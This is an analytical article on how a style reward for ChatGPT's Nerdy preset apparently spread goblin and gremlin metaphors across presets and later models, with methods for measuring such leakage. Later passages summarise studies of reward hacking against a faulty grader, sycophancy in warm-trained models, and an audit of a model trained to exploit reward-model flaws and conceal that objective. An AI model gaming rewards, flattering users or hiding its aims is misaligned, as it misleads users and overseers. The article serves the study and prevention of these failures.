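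This finding seems to conflict with the chart of presets. During training, mentions rose at nearly the same rate in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, however, they grew about fortyfold under Nerdy and by less than two thirds under Default. Proportional growth would have left Nerdy's share of the mentions unchanged. The first measurement follows training, while the second compares two finished models, which may differ in much besides this reward. OpenAI's samples without the Nerdy prompt may have had no system prompt at all, while ChatGPT users get the prompt for their selected preset, and some of those prompts discourage whimsy. The questions also differ. OpenAI does not discuss the discrepancy, and the chart is the better guide to what users saw.

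#### The search of the training data

Finally, OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, its next model, and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". This suggested that the habit could also spread when a later model learns to imitate answers that an earlier model wrote under a reward. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

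OpenAI gives no figure for this step beyond "many." Any large collection of answers will contain some goblins, because people ask for fantasy stories. The finding would have been much stronger with a comparison to an earlier model's data, or a count of goblins in answers on unrelated subjects.

### Testing the causal claim

OpenAI claims that the Nerdy reward made ChatGPT mention goblins more often under the Nerdy preset, and that this increase then spread to the rest of ChatGPT. The evidence is stronger for one claim than for the other.

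People choose their own presets, so differences between users could account for part of the 78-fold gap, but they are unlikely to account for most of it. Those who choose Nerdy may talk more about role-playing games, or about programming, where "gremlin" is an old word for an unexplained fault. Even if their questions were five times as likely to prompt a mention of goblins, a gap of about 16-fold would remain. A stable difference between groups of users also cannot explain why mentions under Nerdy rose fortyfold in about three months.

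The preset's prompt is a more plausible alternative to the reward as an explanation. It instructs the model to undercut pretension through playful language, and a model that got better at following such instructions between December and March would have become more playful even if the grader didn't favor goblins. But in the audit, answers with creatures scored higher than other answers to the same task, which makes the reward the more likely explanation. Both may well have contributed.

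OpenAI also argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT, whereas the goblins were concentrated in the preset it had trained to be playful and nerdy. This argument is weaker than it looks, because "goblin" as a joking name for a person or a nuisance is mostly used in casual, humorous writing. A model that learned this usage from the internet would produce it mostly when asked to be casual and humorous, so the word would be concentrated under Nerdy and Quirky even if no reward had favoured it.

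#### Goblins before the preset

Some evidence suggests that the model had learned the usage before OpenAI offered the preset. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) traces the words through its author's chat history. The first "gremlin" appears on November 23, 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and the first "goblin" on March 27, 2025. Gremlins were frequent that March and April. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reported that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year. OpenAI concedes that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1 and links to a Reddit thread about what ChatGPT calls people. A forum commenter dates such reports to April 2025.

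OpenAI launched the preset, then called Nerd, with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least four months after the early sightings. Unless OpenAI was already training models with the Nerdy reward long before the launch, those goblins had another cause. Ace Linguist suspects social media, because users of Tumblr and Reddit have long called themselves goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI made a deal for Reddit's content in 2024 and reportedly one for Tumblr's. The blogger admits this is a guess. One person's chats can't establish how common the words were, especially since the blogger saw them mainly when writing casually.

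The early goblin metaphors are consistent with OpenAI's explanation. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces occasionally, so some goblin metaphors had to appear before a reward could make them more common. The Nerdy reward may have multiplied the habit, but it probably did not create it, and some of the goblins outside Nerdy would have appeared without it.

#### Could something else have raised both rates?

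The main evidence that the habit leaked from the Nerdy preset is that goblin mentions grew in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt. Leakage would produce that pattern, since both kinds of answer come from the same weights, but so would a common cause. If a general reward model, which scores answers under every prompt, had also learned to score cute metaphors slightly higher, mentions would have risen in both kinds of answer without the habit spreading from one to the other. Fine-tuning on goblin-filled answers between rounds of reinforcement learning could have had the same effect.

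OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, and that reward stood out from the others in the audit. But OpenAI does not report how the other rewards scored creature words. Even a weak preference for those words in a reward applied to every answer could matter more than a strong one in the Nerdy reward, which applied to only a small part of the training.

A controlled experiment could settle whether the Nerdy reward made goblins more common in answers given without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI would start two training runs from the same copy of the model, saved before the Nerdy training. Both runs would use the same questions, other rewards and amount of training under the Nerdy prompt. One would use the original Nerdy reward, and the other a version corrected so that mentioning a creature doesn't change the score. If goblins became more common without the Nerdy prompt only in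 the run with the original reward, that reward must have caused the increase. If they rose equally in both, the cause would be something else. Each run would need several repeats, because the phrases that turn up in early rollouts depend on chance. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, OpenAI could then produce two versions of the next model from each run, one trained on the run's answers and one not.

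OpenAI has not published such a comparison, or any training run without the Nerdy reward. Outside researchers cannot do the experiment on OpenAI's models, but Zhao and colleagues have trained an open model to habitually mention goblins, and their test prompts included the opening line of the Nerdy prompt. The Nerdy reward very probably increased mentions of goblins under Nerdy and probably increased them elsewhere too, but we don't know how many of the mentions elsewhere it accounts for.

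### What each remedy achieved

OpenAI used four remedies between March and April 2026. Two immediately changed what users saw, and the other two could affect only models it had not yet trained.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in mid-March and reports that goblins and gremlins then became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. Based on the earlier numbers, total mentions would fall by about two thirds if everyone who had been using Nerdy moved to other presets and saw goblins mentioned at the average rate there. They would fall by less if many of these users chose Quirky, the next most affected preset on the chart.

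The drop in goblin mentions after OpenAI removed the Nerdy preset confirms that the preset's prompt made the model mention goblins more often. It is weak evidence about the reward's effect, because removing a prompt from the menu doesn't change the model's weights. For the same reason, the removal didn't reduce goblin mentions for people who had never selected Nerdy. Users who liked the preset also lost the parts of it that worked.

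OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These remedies address the causes it had identified and should last longer than a change to the menu. But OpenAI announced them together and reported no results for either, so the April account can't show which works or whether both are necessary.

A filter that deleted every answer containing "frog" would mostly delete good answers about frogs. Pigeons and raccoons are also real animals, and even "goblin" has legitimate uses in fiction and in answers about folklore. A more careful filter would have to judge whether the creature was relevant to the answer. Neither filter would catch unlisted substitutes. If the model has learned to compare small problems to small mischievous beings, it may use "imp" instead.

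#### Why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, after OpenAI had retired Nerdy, and never offered the preset. Yet OpenAI found that goblins and gremlins were more common in its answers than in GPT-5.4's. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 having started training before the investigation found the root cause. By then its fine-tuning data contained many creature words, and a model trained on such data can repeat them without a Nerdy prompt. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 was also trained by reinforcement learning with the old Nerdy reward, which would have been another source of the creature words.

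The rise is the clearest sign in this case that the habit no longer depended on the preset, because nobody could select Nerdy at the time. It does not prove that the Nerdy reward was the original source, since goblins from an older source could also have entered the fine-tuning data. A company may be training its next model while it is still investigating the last one, so a habit it finds in March can already be in the model it releases in April.

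OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The model was already trained, so the company added an instruction to Codex's developer prompt that forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. According to Gizmodo, the instruction appears twice. A copy of the prompt adapted for another coding tool also describes the agent as playful and curious, which may help explain why a coding assistant needed such a rule.

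An instruction of this kind is quick and easy to add, and users can remove it with a command OpenAI published that starts Codex without it. Giving Codex the same tasks with and without the instruction would be an easy way to measure how well it works, but OpenAI gives no such figures. In an informal test, one user asked GPT-5.5 ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and no answer mentioned goblins, either with the Codex prompt or without any prompt. That is too few answers to draw a conclusion from, because a habit that appears in one answer in a hundred would be absent from all ten about 90% of the time. The instruction also leaves the habit in the weights, so the habit can reappear wherever the prompt doesn't forbid it.

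The test of the new reward and the filtered data is how the models OpenAI trained afterwards behave. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked in April that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". GPT-6 began to reach all tiers of ChatGPT in October, according to *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI's account of the goblins stops at GPT-5.5, so it cannot show whether the habit had gone by the time GPT-6 was released.

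### Whether other habits leak unnoticed

Some commentators argue that OpenAI found this habit because it involved a single odd noun, which was easy to notice and to count with a text search. They say most side effects of a reward would be harder to see, such as using more bullet points, calling tools more often, expressing too much confidence, or favouring one way of framing an ambiguous question. If these habits spread as easily as the goblins did, the cases that become public are a small and unrepresentative part of the total.

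The argument is sound as far as it goes. People report what they notice, so a list of known cases will underrepresent inconspicuous ones. The goblin case supports this. Although "goblin" is easy to search for, about four months passed between the first count and the breakdown that pointed to Nerdy. When OpenAI looked further, it also found raccoons, ogres and pigeons, which the original check had not covered.

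A single case cannot show how common the hidden leaks are. If companies notice half of all leaks, there is about one hidden leak for each one they notice. If they notice one in a hundred, there are about 99. OpenAI's account doesn't help to choose between these figures. It is also unclear whether subtler habits leak as readily. The goblins may have multiplied because a grader can consistently favour a distinctive word across thousands of answers. Overconfidence might raise the score on some questions and lower it on others, so that much of the effect cancels out. The effect might instead be stronger, because a grader that can't detect misplaced confidence would reward it nearly everywhere.

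Christoph Riedl, a professor of computer science at Northeastern University, is more worried about the conditions under which companies work. He told Northeastern Global News that they are under pressure to release new models and have limited capacity to test them, and that a company may discover an unwanted behaviour only months after training has built it in. The delay with GPT-5.5 supports his point. Riedl also warned that the next fixation could be far more harmful than goblins, and the article gives the example of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which kept raising baseless claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. That comparison is misleading as evidence about rewards. Mother Jones noted that Grok's developer, xAI, blamed an employee's unauthorised modification, which is a different kind of failure from a reward whose effects spread beyond its prompt.

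The goblin case shows that a style reward can go wrong at a leading company, in a product with hundreds of millions of users. To estimate how often this happens, a company would have to choose a range of behaviours before anyone complained about them, then check how many had become more common under prompts where it had never rewarded them.

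## Measuring whether a rewarded habit has reached other presets

OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT's presets shows how hard leakage is to recognise. One sample question asks whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, and the Friendly answer calls the animal a "fuzzy chaos gremlin". The answers under the other six options don't mention gremlins. A single answer can't show whether the word leaked from Nerdy or is Friendly's usual light wit. To find out, a developer would have to ask the model the question many times under the Friendly prompt, both with the weights from before the Nerdy training and with those from after it, and compare the answers.

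### The test grid

A full test does this for every preset at once. The developer fixes one set of questions, since users of different presets ask about different things. The developer then trains several versions of the model and has each version answer all the questions under every preset's prompt and with no system prompt. Suppose the concern is a tic that Quirky's style reward may have encouraged. The developer would need these versions:

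| Version of the model | What its answers show |
|---|---|
| Before the preset training | How common the tic already was under each prompt |
| After training with Quirky's style reward | How common it has become under each prompt |
| After the same training without that reward | How much of the rise has another cause |
| After training with another preset's reward | Whether the tic also spreads from that preset |

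Zhao and colleagues built a large grid of this kind with two small open models, four behaviours and 15 training prompts. They trained a separate copy for each combination (120 in all) and tested every copy under every prompt. They also tested with prompts not used in training, including a world-weary detective, a Python programmer, a string of random characters and OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to talk about creatures. Such prompts are useful because software developers write system prompts that the model's maker has never seen.

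A company can't easily train a large model 120 times. If it trains all its presets together, the most useful extra run is one without the suspect reward, as in the goblin case.

### Narrowness and log-odds

The grid produces a lot of rates, and a developer needs a way to summarise them. Zhao and colleagues use narrowness. If *B*(*t*; *c*) is the rate of a behaviour under test prompt *t* in a model trained under prompt *c*, then

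narrowness(*c*) = *B*(*c*; *c*) − average of *B*(*t*; *c*) over the other test prompts.

The average across the other prompts excludes any that explicitly ask for the behaviour. In one experiment, models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under the others. Narrowness is the difference between these rates, 63.4 percentage points. Models with a different training history had rates of 72.8% and 68.0%, so their narrowness was 4.8 points.

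Narrowness is zero both when a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under every prompt and when it never mentions them. Because it uses an average across the other presets, it can also miss one that is badly affected if most are not. Nor does it account for how common the behaviour was before training. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to praise users for correct solutions and then tested them on wrong ones, the models endorsed the wrong solution 67.1% of the time under the training prompt and 46.1% under others. The difference gives a narrowness of 21 points, but it doesn't show how much of the 46.1% came from the training.

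The change in log-odds compares each prompt with its own starting point. The odds of a behaviour with rate *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the change is

ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)],

where *p*₀ is the rate before training and *p*₁ the rate after. A change of +1 means that the odds have grown by a factor of about 2.72.

The two measures can disagree completely. The rates in this example are invented:

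| | Before training | After training | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic under the preset | 0.40% | 1.08% | +0.68 | +1.00 |
| Tic under the default persona | 0.005% | 0.0136% | +0.0086 | +1.00 |
| Gap between them | 0.40 points | 1.07 points | +0.67 | |

Training raised the tic's rate about 2.7 times in both the preset and the default persona, so in relative terms the leakage is complete. With the default persona as the only other condition, narrowness is the gap between these two rates, shown in the last row. That gap has more than doubled, which makes the tic look well confined to its preset even though training affected both equally in relative terms.

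Log-odds suit this comparison because of how a model chooses words. It computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 1 to one token's score multiplies that token's odds by 2.72, whether the token was common or rare. The effect in percentage points depends heavily on the starting rate. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, a study of how persona prompts affect a model's choices, give the general formula. If the log-odds change by η, the rate changes by

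*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)(e^η − 1) / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀e^η).

With η = 1, a rate of 50% rises by 23 percentage points, a rate of 95% by 3, and a rate of 0.005% by less than 0.01.

Which measure to use depends on the decision. Deciding whether a model is fit for release mainly requires the rate under each preset, because that is what users will see. In a million default answers, the tic in the example would go from about 50 appearances to 136, which is too small a change to justify delaying a release. The log-odds are more useful for deciding whether to keep using the reward. If five rounds of training each added 1.00 to the log-odds, the default rate would rise from 0.005% to 0.74%. The rate under the preset would reach 37%, so the tic would still look confined if judged by narrowness. Narrowness is most useful for comparing training prompts when the behaviour is common, as it was in the experiments of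 Zhao and colleagues.

The change in the run without the reward should also be subtracted. Suppose the default rate rose to 0.009% in that run, perhaps because a general reward model also gives the tic higher scores. That is a log-odds change of 0.59, so the preset's reward would account for only 0.41 of the full 1.00.

### How many answers the test needs

Rare tics are expensive to measure. The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each version of the model is

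*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

In the formula, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting the rise under the preset, from 0.40% to 1.08%, takes about 2,500 answers from each version. Detecting the rise under the default persona, from 0.005% to 0.0136%, takes about 197,000 from each. With 200,000 answers from each version, the developer would expect to find the tic about 10 times before training and 27 times after.

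A smaller test can easily miss the tic. If the true rate is 0.0136%, a batch of 10,000 answers has about a one in four chance of not containing it. Testing three versions of a model under seven presets with 200,000 answers each would take 4.2 million answers. Distinguishing 0.0136% from the 0.009% in the run without the reward is harder and would take about 840,000 answers from each version. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Asking 200 questions a thousand times each would measure the rate for those questions precisely but give much less information about other questions.

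#### Reading the probabilities directly

A developer with access to the weights can measure the tic with less work by reading its probability instead of waiting for it to appear. The developer runs a fixed set of existing answers through the model under a given prompt and records, at every position, the probability of the token that begins "goblin". Adding these probabilities up over an answer gives roughly the number of goblins to expect. If answers average 300 tokens, the example's default rates correspond to about one chance in 6 million per token before training and one in 2.2 million after. That difference is too small to notice by reading answers, but the developer can calculate it from the model's output probabilities.

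Ren and colleagues had open models choose between two labelled options and used the exact probability of each choice. For models they could reach only through a company's interface, they had to sample answers and count them, because not all of these interfaces provide exact probabilities. OpenAI could therefore use exact probabilities to run this check on ChatGPT, but outside researchers probably could not.

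Measuring a tic's probability in fixed answers is less reliable when the tic can appear anywhere in a long answer. The word "goblin" usually appears in a metaphor, so if the fixed answers contain no metaphors, the measurement misses the places where the model would be likely to write it. Many chatbots also discard very unlikely tokens when they generate text, so a small rise in probability may never affect what users see. The method works best as a quick way to choose which presets to test with a large sample.

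### Separating the prompt from the training

A preset's prompt can change behaviour it doesn't mention, even without training on that prompt. A tester who compares presets only after training could mistake this effect for leakage.

Ren and colleagues studied the effect in models that simulate people. They gave each model a user's profile and asked it to choose on that user's behalf. Some questions were about risk and others were about taste, such as whether to pick a bold, vivid phone wallpaper or a plain one. The researchers then added a clause to the profile saying that the user favoured uncertain outcomes with possible gains. If the clause worked selectively, it would change the choices about risk but not those about taste.

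Across eight models, including GPT-5.5, the share of bold choices on 16 questions of taste rose by an average of 43 percentage points, with increases ranging from 10 to 80 points. The starting profile described a cautious user, which left plenty of room for a rise. But in a related test on two of the models, describing the user as punctual or attentive to detail had little effect on such choices, so a longer profile alone doesn't explain the rise.

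The researchers also tried to stop the effect by stating the user's taste. They tested this on five open models with 477 constructed decision problems, and counted a problem as affected if changing the user's attitude in the profile moved the probability of a choice by more than 15 points. With a profile describing a strong preference for muted or vivid colours, at most 3.6% of problems were affected. With one describing no consistent leaning, between 37.7% and 76.3% were. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. The models could often report correctly that the user had no preference and then choose as if there were one, so asking a model about its instructions is a poor test of whether it follows them.

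An instruction limiting the scope of the profile helped only partly. It stated that the user's attitude to risk applied only to decisions involving risk or money, and that the user otherwise had ordinary, understated tastes. In ten-turn conversations, the instruction reduced the unwanted shift in all eight models, but only three kept the shift below 5 points at every turn measured while still responding properly to questions about risk. In GPT-5.5, the shift was zero at the first turn and 20 points at the fifth. In Qwen3.5-397B, it grew from 22 points to 52 by the tenth turn.

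The wording of the instruction also mattered. In a separate comparison on two of the models, the researchers counted how often each instruction removed most of the shift without spoiling the intended effect. Limiting the scope and naming ordinary tastes as the fallback worked in 23 of 31 cases. Limiting the scope alone worked in 13, and forbidding the model to let the attitude affect unrelated choices worked in 5. A preset's author might therefore do better to ask for plain, conventional code than to ask the model to keep its playfulness out of the code. This is an inference, because choosing wallpaper for an imaginary user differs from writing in a preset's voice.

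The weights stayed the same throughout these experiments, so none of the shifts was leakage. To separate the effects of the prompt from those of training, a tester can compare different prompts on the same weights, and different weights under the same prompt. When developers reword a prompt and retrain the model for the same release, as they often do, the tester should also run the old prompt on the new weights. The tests should also include long conversations, since a prompt that works at the first turn may have less effect by the fifth.

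### Habits that a word search cannot find

Some of the most important habits have no characteristic word. A model may agree with users too readily, make more mistakes, or refuse the wrong requests. To measure these, the developer needs questions with known answers, or a judge that reads each response.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether a friendlier style changes the substance of answers. They collected 3,667 message-and-reply pairs from real chatbot conversations and had each reply rewritten to be warmer without changing its content. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models of 8 to 70 billion weights on the rewritten replies.

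The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, from starting rates between 4% and 35%. The abstract gives a higher figure of 10 to 30 points. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the version published in Nature, gives the example of a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models respond that this is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing an "interesting response" and discuss it as if it could help.

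The gap in errors between the warm models and the originals widened when users stated a false belief or said they were sad. When the question included a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher. When users said they were sad, it was 11.9 points higher, compared with 6.8 for the same questions without any personal remarks. A test with only neutral questions would have missed much of the problem.

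Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of content, so they also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models gave shorter answers, but the average rise in errors was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. Asking for warmth in a system prompt instead of training for it had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, raising errors by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another when users stated false beliefs.

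A friendlier style made these five models less likely to answer correctly. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Much of this fits the literal wording of OpenAI's statement that a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows, but a model can keep its abilities and use them less reliably. The study didn't test ChatGPT's presets, and OpenAI may train Friendly in a way that avoids the problem. It would have to publish error rates for each preset to show that.

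Ibrahim and colleagues compared whole models and did not measure leakage between prompts. A developer could extend their experiment by training warmth only under Friendly's prompt and then counting errors under Efficient. Efficient's prompt could suppress every warm phrase but leave the readiness to agree, which would produce short, plain, wrong answers that readers would not trace to Friendly.

Habits of this kind are common enough to measure with few answers. Detecting a rise in errors from 20% to 27.4% takes only about 510 answers from each version, by the same formula that gave 197,000 for the rare tic. A test of agreement should include users who are right as well as users who are wrong, because a model that contradicts everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. A test of refusals should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. If an AI judge marks the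 answers, it should be given the correct answer to each question, since it might otherwise be lenient towards mistakes made in a charming tone. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o as their judge and checked its marks against marks given by people.

### Finding habits that nobody predicted

All these tests require the developer to know which habit to look for. A developer can find unknown habits by comparing two versions of a model's answers to the same questions under the same prompt. A simple program can count every word and short phrase and list those whose frequency has changed most. This would have put "goblin" at the top of the list without a user having to complain. For habits without a fixed wording, an AI model can read batches of answers from both versions and suggest differences, such as that the new version more often ends with a question. Another model then checks each suggestion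 on fresh answers, without knowing which version wrote them.

A suggested habit should count only if it appears again in fresh answers that were not used to find it. A program that compares 1,000 phrases at the 5% significance level will flag about 50 of them even if nothing has changed, and an AI model asked to find differences will also tend to find some. If there are many suggested habits to check, the test on the fresh answers should use a stricter threshold.

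A 2025 experiment at Anthropic shows that an AI model can do the checking, but that the search is hard without the right access. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). One supposed flaw was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and left out the other five.

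To measure the resulting habits, another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified each answer by whether a habit could have appeared in it and whether it did. The rate was the number of answers with the habit divided by the number where it was possible. If 1% of answers contain a recipe and every recipe contains chocolate, the rate is 100% by this measure, but it would be 1% if divided by all answers. The same method would suit a preset whose habit appears only in explanations of code.

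The 47 trained habits became more common, but so did the five that the researchers had never rewarded. The model had learned a general tendency to do what reward models were said to score highly. A developer who checks only the habits that a grader is known to reward could therefore miss related ones.

Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded, after between 1.5 and 31 hours of work in total. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, worked for more than 70 hours without finding the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the habits. Auditors didn't always understand the habits they noticed. For example, the model tended to add facts such as atomic numbers in brackets, and some auditors spent time searching these for coded messages.

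The teams that succeeded did so by finding the invented documents in the training data. They did not compare the model's answers with those of an earlier version, and the rules restricted their use of other models, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well such comparisons work. Marks and colleagues briefly tried a related technique, which compares a model's internal activity at different stages of training, and found it ineffective for this task. The task was also unusual. Training the model to conceal its objective had made the search harder, but the documents made it easier by stating the flaws outright. A developer checking presets usually has no such documents to find, but it does have the earlier weights, the rollouts and each grader's scores for them, so it can audit its rewards as OpenAI did.

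## How a reward under one preset changes answers under the others

A reward that a developer gives only under the Quirky prompt can change answers under Default in three ways. The model uses the same weights under both prompts, so an update made for one also affects the other. The developer may reuse Quirky's answers as training data for the default persona. And the scores may train the model toward the grader's own preferences.

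### Shared weights

Take one answer *y* to one prompt *u*, where the prompt means the system prompt and the question together. For each weight in the model, a program can work out how much the logarithm of the answer's probability would rise if that weight went up slightly. The list of these numbers, one per weight, is the answer's gradient. Two answers have similar gradients if the same changes to the weights make both more likely. To measure the similarity, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products:

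*K*(*y*, *u*; *y*′, *u*′) = ∇log π_θ(*y* | *u*) · ∇log π_θ(*y*′ | *u*′).

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this quantity to express how fast an answer's probability changes during reinforcement learning:

d/d*t* log π_θ(*y* | *u*) = (1/*N*) Σ_*u*′ Cov[*r*(*u*′, *y*′), *K*(*y*, *u*; *y*′, *u*′)].

The left side is how fast the log-probability of *y* changes with training time *t*. On the right, the sum runs over all *N* training prompts *u*′. Each *y*′ is an answer to *u*′ drawn with the model's current probabilities, and *r*(*u*′, *y*′) is its reward. Cov is the covariance across these answers, and it is positive if answers with higher rewards tend to have gradients more similar to that of *y*.

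The formula follows from the training step, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. That direction is the sum of the gradients of every answer's log-probability, each multiplied by the answer's probability and reward. Multiplying the step by the gradient for *y* gives the change in the log-probability of *y*, which produces the *K* terms. The result is a covariance because the probabilities of all answers to a prompt sum to one. An equal reward for every answer therefore changes nothing.

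Suppose that under Quirky, a quarter of the model's answers explain bread with gremlins and earn a reward of 0.80, while the rest explain it plainly and earn 0.60. Let *y* be a gremlin answer under Default. If *K* is +3 for Quirky's gremlin answers and −1 for its plain ones, the average of *K* is zero, and its covariance with the reward is 0.25 × 0.80 × 3 − 0.75 × 0.60 × 1 = 0.15. Because the covariance is positive, the gremlin answer becomes more likely under Default, although no grader has scored any answer under that preset.

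A reward under one preset can change answers under the others only because the presets share weights. If each preset had its own weights, the gradient of an answer would be zero for every weight belonging to another preset. For a Quirky answer and a Default answer, every product in *K* would then include a zero, so the terms from other presets would vanish.

The formula is exact only for very small steps of the simplest training algorithm. Most developers use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, and the gradients change as the model learns. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining the direction of the next update than for predicting the result of a long training run.

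#### One preset and the default persona

With only two conditions and one tic, the formula becomes much simpler. Let *g*_P be the gradient of the tic's log-odds under the preset's prompt and *g*_D the same gradient under the default persona. The developer pays a bonus *b* for the tic under the preset and nothing under the default. If the tic's rate under the preset is *p*, a step of size η changes the weights by

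η*b* *p*(1 − *p*) *g*_P,

where *p*(1 − *p*) is how fast the rate rises with the log-odds. To get the change in log-odds under each condition, multiply this step by that condition's gradient:

preset: η*b* *p*(1 − *p*) (*g*_P · *g*_P)

default: η*b* *p*(1 − *p*) (*g*_D · *g*_P).

Dividing the second by the first cancels everything that depends on the reward:

leakage = (*g*_D · *g*_P) / (*g*_P · *g*_P).

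Leakage, as a share of the preset's own change in log-odds, is the overlap between the two gradients divided by the overlap of the preset's gradient with itself. A smaller bonus or a shorter run reduces the tic under both conditions but leaves this share the same, as long as the gradients don't change much.

Suppose a model has three weights, one that affects the tic under both prompts, one that affects it only under the preset, and one that affects it only under the default. If their effects are equal, the gradients are *g*_P = (1, 1, 0) and *g*_D = (1, 0, 1). The overlap is 1 and the preset's overlap with itself is 2, so the leakage is 1/2. If the shared weight had three times the effect of the others, the gradients would be (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and the leakage would be 9/10. The ratio can also exceed 1 if the tic is more sensitive to the shared weight under the default than under the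 preset. It can be negative if the same change in a weight makes the tic more likely under one prompt and less likely under the other.

The table shows the effect of three values of the ratio on the invented tic from the discussion of measurement. The tic starts at 0.005% under the default, and each round of training adds 1.00 to its log-odds under the preset.

| Overlap | Default rate after one round | Default rate after five rounds |
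|---|---|---|
| Full (1) | 0.0136% | 0.74% |
| Half (0.5) | 0.0082% | 0.061% |
| None (0) | 0.005% | 0.005% |

Halving the overlap cuts the growth in the default rate by much more than half. Over five rounds, the rate grows about 148-fold with full overlap and 12-fold with half, because each round adds to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds.

OpenAI found that creature mentions grew by nearly the same proportion during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. For a rare word, the growth factor is roughly the exponential of the change in log-odds, so the leakage is roughly the logarithm of the growth factor without the prompt divided by the logarithm of the growth factor with it. If mentions grew 8-fold with the prompt and 7-fold without it, the leakage would be ln 7 / ln 8 = 0.94. With a leakage of 0.5, mentions that grew 8-fold with the prompt would grow only 2.8-fold without it.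 If the Nerdy reward caused both increases, near-equal growth means that nearly all of the change was in weights that affect the word with or without the prompt.

The same calculation gives different results for the finished models. If the Nerdy reward were the only cause of the rise in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the leakage would be about 0.58 for Quirky, 0.46 for Cynical, 0.35 for Friendly and 0.13 for Default. These values fit the idea that gradients overlap more when the prompts ask for similar styles, but they are rough estimates, because the other presets had also changed and may have had their own rewards that favoured mentions of creatures.

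#### Why some overlap is hard to avoid

A reward under one preset affects the others partly through the last step of producing a token. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called features. Each token has a row of weights in the final layer, and its score is the dot product of that row and the features. Rewarding "gremlin" under Quirky adds a small multiple of Quirky's features to the row for "gremlin". The score for "gremlin" under Default then changes by that multiple times the dot product of Default's features and Quirky's. If the two sets of features point in broadly the same direction, the score goes up.

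Features from different samples usually point in similar directions, at least in the two models examined in Tomihari's *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026). On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, their average similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. The lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, so no pair pointed in opposing directions. Tomihari proves that if this similarity is never negative, the part of the update that depends on it favors the rewarded token over every other token in any context.

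Tomihari compared ordinary samples, not presets, and training also changes the earlier layers, which can learn to distinguish prompts. But two presets answering the same question share more text than two unrelated samples do, so some overlap in the final layer is likely. Zhao and colleagues propose a broader source of overlap, a default persona that influences answers under every prompt.

### Whether other training pushes a tic back down

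So far the default persona has had no rewards of its own. In practice developers train it too, and that training might remove a tic that doesn't belong there. Li and colleagues studied this kind of opposing pressure in a model small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of every possible answer.

The model had two layers and 101,706 weights, and its task was to multiply two numbers between 2 and 9. There were 64 questions and 100 possible answers, from "00" to "99". The researchers gave it a deliberately faulty grader, which accepted the correct answer to each question and also one wrong answer. They kept the number of errors in the grader the same and varied only how much the questions shared them, from a different wrong answer for every question to the same one for all 64.

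The researchers measured the hack fraction, the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over the questions. It fell from 0.128 before reinforcement learning to 0.025 after it when each wrong answer was acceptable on only one question, but rose to an average of 0.160 when one wrong answer was acceptable everywhere. The share of correct answers rose from 44% to 97% in the first case and to 84% in the second.

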